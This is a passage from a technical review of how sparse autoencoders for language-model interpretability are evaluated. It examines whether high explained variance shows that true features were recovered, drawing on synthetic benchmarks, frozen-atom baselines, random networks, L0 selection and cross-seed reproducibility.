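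Removing dense latents did not stop large directions from dominating the score. Delisle and Tan found that, for the typical Gemma Scope 2 SAE, the unexplained share outside the first principal component was 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. For the original Gemma Scope, which has dense latents, the two were nearly equal. The collections cover different models, but an SAE with no dense latents can still get much of its score from one direction. The latents that rebuild the large values needn't be active often, because those values occur on few tokens. In GPT-2, SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents on that direction for the 1.4% of tokens with the largest activations, and about 3 on other tokens.

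Researchers can instead handle the dense part separately from the SAE. Delisle and Tan subtracted the first principal component, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the unexplained share outside the component from 33% to 22% and the increase in the model's loss by 44%. Nearly all of this gain remained when they counted the component as one of the 64 coefficients. On the other eight models, the unexplained share fell by only 1% to 5% of its value.

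Another method, *whitening*, rescales the activations so that their variance is more equal across directions. On Qwen, it reduced the error outside the first component by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Anyone choosing by ordinary explained variance would therefore have rejected the SAE that was better at reconstructing the activations outside the first component.

Two other designs change how many atoms a dense signal needs or how much it adds to $L_0$. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets one latent take both signs, so it can replace an opposite pair. This saves an atom but leaves $L_0$ unchanged, because the signed latent is active whenever either member of the pair would have been. McDougall and colleagues gave some of their transcoders a direct linear connection from input to output, which improved explained variance at a given $L_0$. Part of that improvement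 comes from moving dense computation into the connection, which operates on every input but isn't counted in $L_0$.

### Reporting the dense part separately

In the invented example, an SAE explained 0.80 of the variance with an $L_0$ of 50, and opposite pairs along 10 directions supplied 0.40 of it. Setting the dense latents to zero would lower the score to 0.40 with an $L_0$ of 40. This understates the sparse latents, because the total still includes the variance that the dense latents had been handling. Removing those 10 directions from both the activations and the reconstructions gives a fairer score:

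$$\frac{0.80 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.67$$

Researchers could report this number beside the ordinary score, along with the share of $L_0$ that dense latents use (10 out of 50 here) and the score of PCA with 50 components. They should also report explained variance outside the largest principal components, because a frequency threshold misses dense latents that training has split into less frequent ones. It also misses directions that matter on only a few tokens.

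The preprocessing also needs to be stated. Delisle and Tan scored the same OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2 in two ways. On the original activations, the unexplained share outside the first component was 10.9 times the overall share. When they centred and rescaled each activation, as in the SAE's training, the ratio was 1.03.

Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a small group of dense latents reconstructs the entire activation, while a huge number of others each detect one pair of adjacent words. The average latent would be easy to interpret, but the dense ones would not be. They recommend weighting each latent's interpretability by how often it is active, which would give such an SAE a lower score.

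## Does high explained variance show that the right features were found?

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. They can check this on artificial activations, which they build from features they choose. On real activations, they can replace part of the SAE or the network with random numbers and measure how much of the explained variance remains.

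### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction. On average, 20 features were active at once, with strengths around 1. The researchers then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target $L_0$ of 20, so both settings matched the data. They compared four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.

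When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second version, the most common features were active on 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

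An SAE can therefore explain 0.7 of the variance and miss nearly every feature. But this artificial setting is much more crowded than a language model's activations. Fletcher and colleagues proved a limit by which a dictionary of this size could explain up to 0.97 of the variance of pure noise in 100 dimensions, so a score of 0.67 here is not evidence of structure. For 20 active atoms in Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 0.19.

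Crowding also makes features hard to detect. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce a typical overlap of 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, with any inactive feature. By chance, dozens of the 3,180 inactive features will look as strong as an active one. The TopK result shows that the activations still contained enough information to recover the features, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit on each input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

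The figures for unequal frequencies look better when we weight features by how often they occur. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. In this data set, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43%, the share TopK recovered, account for almost 99%. The rarest half account for only 0.7%, so an SAE could miss all of them and lose less than 1% of the variance. We therefore can't tell from explained variance, however high, whether a dictionary contains rare features.

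### A larger artificial benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. The benchmark's standard SAE deliberately has too few latents (4,096) to represent every feature, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

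The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The first pairs each atom with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that make the cosines as large as possible, and averages those cosines. The second treats each latent as a detector for the feature its atom matches best and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most inputs that have the feature and few that don't.

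Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures of recovery, with F1 scores of up to about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. SAEs that choose their atoms by greedy search, which Costa and colleagues developed, had the highest explained variance but did poorly on recovery. Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the features were easy to read from the activations even though the SAEs failed to separate them.

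When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlapped more. The greedy SAEs then explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, while the other designs explained less of the variance. This suggests that greedy search can raise its score by using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error left after each step. A better search for active atoms therefore doesn't necessarily make the reconstruction score more informative.

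Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. To measure recovery, they found the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any atom, then averaged these values over the features.

| Design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
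| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

They take this to confirm that high explained variance can go with poor recovery, and BatchTopK's explained variance of 0.80 and recovery of 0.32 support them. But the table also supports using explained variance to compare SAEs, since the SAE with the highest explained variance also had the best features. At $k=20$, explained variance and recovery rank the four designs in the same order, and at $k=100$ they disagree only about two designs that are nearly tied.

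The two studies got opposite results for Matryoshka SAEs, which ranked first for recovery in one and last in the other. The studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and either difference could explain the conflict. Whether explained variance ranks SAEs correctly seems to depend on which designs researchers compare and how they train them.

### How a wrong L0 produces wrong features

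Even perfect training can produce the wrong dictionary if training allows too few active atoms per input. Schnass (2013) gave a simple example in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*. Suppose every input contains two of three perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1 or −1, and all combinations are equally common. If only one atom may be used per input, a dictionary of the three true features captures one of the two features present, so its explained variance is 0.5.

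If we replace the third atom with one halfway between the first and third features, the dictionary becomes wrong, but the explained variance rises to 7/12, or 0.58. In one input out of six, these two features occur together with the same sign, and the new atom explains the whole input. In every other input, one of the two unchanged atoms still explains half. Even tilting the third atom slightly towards the first feature improves the score, so training that started from the true dictionary would move away from it.

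Schnass also proved that the true dictionary is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves the fit, under certain conditions. Each signal must have a few large components, and the atoms for those components must always approximate it clearly better than any other set of the same size. The true atoms must also be spread evenly enough. With enough data, there is a local optimum close to the true dictionary, but training could still end up at a different one.

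In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the same effect in SAEs. They used five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made the first tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an $L_0$ of 2 learned all five features. They then initialized an SAE with this correct solution and trained it with an $L_0$ of 1.8. The atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the first feature tended to occur without the others, the four atoms gained a negative component of it. In a language model, this could add a nonsensical negative component of "Harry Potter" to the atom for French poetry.

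A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an $L_0$ of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. A researcher comparing the two on a sparsity-fidelity plot would have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when $L_0$ is too low. This is a stronger objection to explained variance than a training failure would be, because better training would make the problem worse.

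Setting $L_0$ too high also mixed features, but less thoroughly. At an $L_0$ of 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose $L_0$ was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose $L_0$ was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

On a real network, nobody knows the right $L_0$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average cosine between atoms, ignoring signs:

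$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(a_i,a_j)\rvert$$

Atoms that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so this number should be lowest when $L_0$ is right. In the 50-feature test, it was lowest at an $L_0$ of 11. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once $L_0$ fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents identify a given concept, also worked best at about 200. Many public SAEs have an $L_0$ below 100, which these results suggest is too low.

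The estimate is rough. At one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so it could only rule out values that were clearly too low. There may also be no single right $L_0$. At an $L_0$ of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed, probably because no single threshold works for all of them.

A high $L_0$ can also make reconstruction trivial. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on activations of length 64, built from 256 features with an average of four to eight active. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none recovered the full dictionary, and most features had no atom close to them. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, which works out to 75 to 123 active latents per input. Sixty-four independent atoms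 can rebuild any vector of length 64, so these SAEs had enough active latents to reconstruct any activation. The experiment shows that a sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee sparsity, but it doesn't test whether good reconstruction at a low $L_0$ finds the right features.

### SAEs with random atoms

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random and trained the rest as usual. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned a network's features, these crippled versions should do much worse. There were three:

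- The *frozen decoder* has random atoms that never change, so training can only adjust which atoms are active and how strongly.
- The *frozen encoder* has random directions for detecting latents. Training adjusts their thresholds and the atoms.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random atoms and lets training turn them, but each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

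They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens for each version. The table gives averages over three training runs of JumpReLU SAEs with an $L_0$ of 160. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one or five latents most relevant to a concept; guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, researchers change latents so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan, and check whether it still says that people in Paris speak French.

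| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

They also had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents and use the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. For BatchTopK SAEs, these predictions were 90% accurate with full training and 88% with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70% accuracy.

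Fully trained SAEs explain more variance than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs on all the standard measures. The SAEs with a fully frozen part left 2.6 to 2.9 times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen one left 1.4 times as much. By the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, multiplying the number of latents by 128 raises explained variance by only about 0.12, so a gap of 0.06 is not small. In Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

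The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest, is also much less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. Training can therefore give it a component of 0.6 in any direction, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. If four atoms turn towards the same feature, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with that feature.

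A soft-frozen atom can line up exactly with a feature only if its starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any atom starting that close to a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and they infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions. Their calculation is right, but they overlook how much an atom can learn without lining up exactly.

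They also varied how far the atoms of BatchTopK SAEs could turn, which shows how much difference turning makes. All the SAEs in this table began with atoms in uniformly random directions.

| How far an atom may turn | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18 degrees | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26 degrees | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
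| 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Learning the atoms' directions raises explained variance by 0.42, and 62% of that gain comes within the first 18 degrees of rotation. Causal editing improves along with explained variance, but probing barely changes until the limit on rotation is removed.

The soft-frozen result does support a narrower criticism, that high explained variance doesn't show that individual atoms point along the network's features. At least 64% of each atom's squared length lies along its random initial direction, yet the SAE still explains 0.79 of the variance. Ordinary SAEs may have the same problem early in training. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most atoms were still close to where they had started, and ended at 0.86.

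Explained variance also depends on how the random atoms are chosen. The frozen decoder in the first table has atoms drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. For BatchTopK SAEs, this raised explained variance to 0.57, from 0.43 with uniformly random atoms. The gain of 0.14 came from favouring the directions in which activations vary most, without learning any atoms.

The case against SAEs is stronger on the other measures, but some of the ties between SAEs and baselines are uninformative. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At Gemma's layer 19, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so a baseline whose edits did nothing would nearly match them.

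Probing scores are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the same Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds. In single-latent probing, the scores of two SAEs had to differ by 0.035 to reliably tell them apart with one evaluation each. The difference between 0.70 and 0.69 in the first table is much smaller than that. Probing scores can also reach their ceiling while SAEs still differ in how well they recover the true features. On artificial data with known features, probes using 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between atoms and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

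Reconstruction error separated SAEs more cleanly than any other measure Chanin examined. This fits the results from the frozen baselines, where explained variance was the only score that always fell significantly. Explained variance is sensitive to whether training has improved the dictionary, but a high value doesn't show that the dictionary is right.

### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network rather than the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. One had the weights from before training, one had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one kept the trained word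 vectors but randomised the rest.

One control removes the text itself by giving the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so the same word gets a different vector every time it occurs.

In many settings, SAEs for random and trained models had similar explained variance and interpretability scores. For the control, which used activations computed from noise, interpretability was close to chance and explained variance was often far lower. So not all activations give high explained variance, but a high value isn't evidence that the network has learned anything, because SAEs for untrained networks often do just as well.

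Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones: the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, computed on the texts that activated it most. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The SAEs for random models had mostly learned single-word latents, which are easy to describe and so get good interpretability scores.

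A defender of SAEs can say that these latents are correct. Text is sparse to begin with, since any one word or topic is absent from most sentences, and a random network may simply pass that structure on. Heap and colleagues show how this works for a single layer. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of atoms plus noise, $x = Dz + \epsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

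The same sparse values $z$ now multiply a different set of atoms, $WD$. An SAE that finds those atoms has found real structure, but that structure comes from the text.

Random networks may also create some of the sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, and SAEs could then reconstruct the outputs as well as the original vectors, using a sparser code. The same happened with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure to preserve. They leave open whether preserving or creating sparse structure matters more in full language models. Creating it would be the bigger problem for explained variance as a test of features, since part of the score would then come from the network's architecture, whatever its input or training.

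Other studies have found clear differences between trained and random networks. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model, interpretability scores were much better with trained weights. Among Heap and colleagues' smallest models, random networks also scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a network trained on chess than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because its meaningful units are rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be. If they are right, random networks are a particularly demanding baseline for language models.

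### Baselines to report with a score

An explained variance of 0.85 means little until we know what a random alternative would have scored with the same number of latents, $L_0$ and training data. Different alternatives test different claims:

| Baseline | What a clear gap supports |
|---|---|
| Random frozen atoms with the activations' covariance | Training found better atoms than chance would |
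| The same network with random weights | Training the network added structure that SAEs can use |
| Gaussian vectors with the activations' covariance | The activations have structure beyond their covariance |

The JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma score 0.85, which is 0.27 higher than the first baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their frozen versions alongside any new SAE design, with several random seeds, and considering the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single verdict. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them.

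Comparisons of explained variance with a random baseline should also exclude the directions that dominate the variance, because including them would make the gap look smaller. When Delisle and Tan halved the number of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, explained variance fell by only 0.001 overall, but by 0.027 outside the first principal component.

None of these baselines tests whether the atoms are the right ones. Retraining the SAE with a different random seed comes closer, because atoms that reflect the network should reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average atom reappeared in about 75% of runs, and most atoms reappeared in either nearly all of them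 or almost none.

The atoms that reappeared in nearly every run accounted for most of the explained variance. Removing some of them lowered it far more than removing four times as many of the atoms that almost never reappeared. The larger number was chosen because the unstable atoms were active less often. Together, the unstable atoms still covered much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't pure noise. This is another case of the feature fallacy, since many different sets of atoms can cover the same space.

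Repeating the training should also expose a soft-frozen decoder. If atoms in two runs turned 37 degrees towards the same feature from unrelated starting points, each would have a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, but their cosine with each other would be only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, well below the threshold.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the atoms are correct. When $L_0$ is too low, mixing features reduces the error in every run, so all the runs could learn the same mixtures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that cutting the training data to a hundredth hardly changed how much of the model's loss an SAE recovered (0.964 instead of 0.965 in one comparison), but warns that matching scores like these don't guarantee reproducible features.
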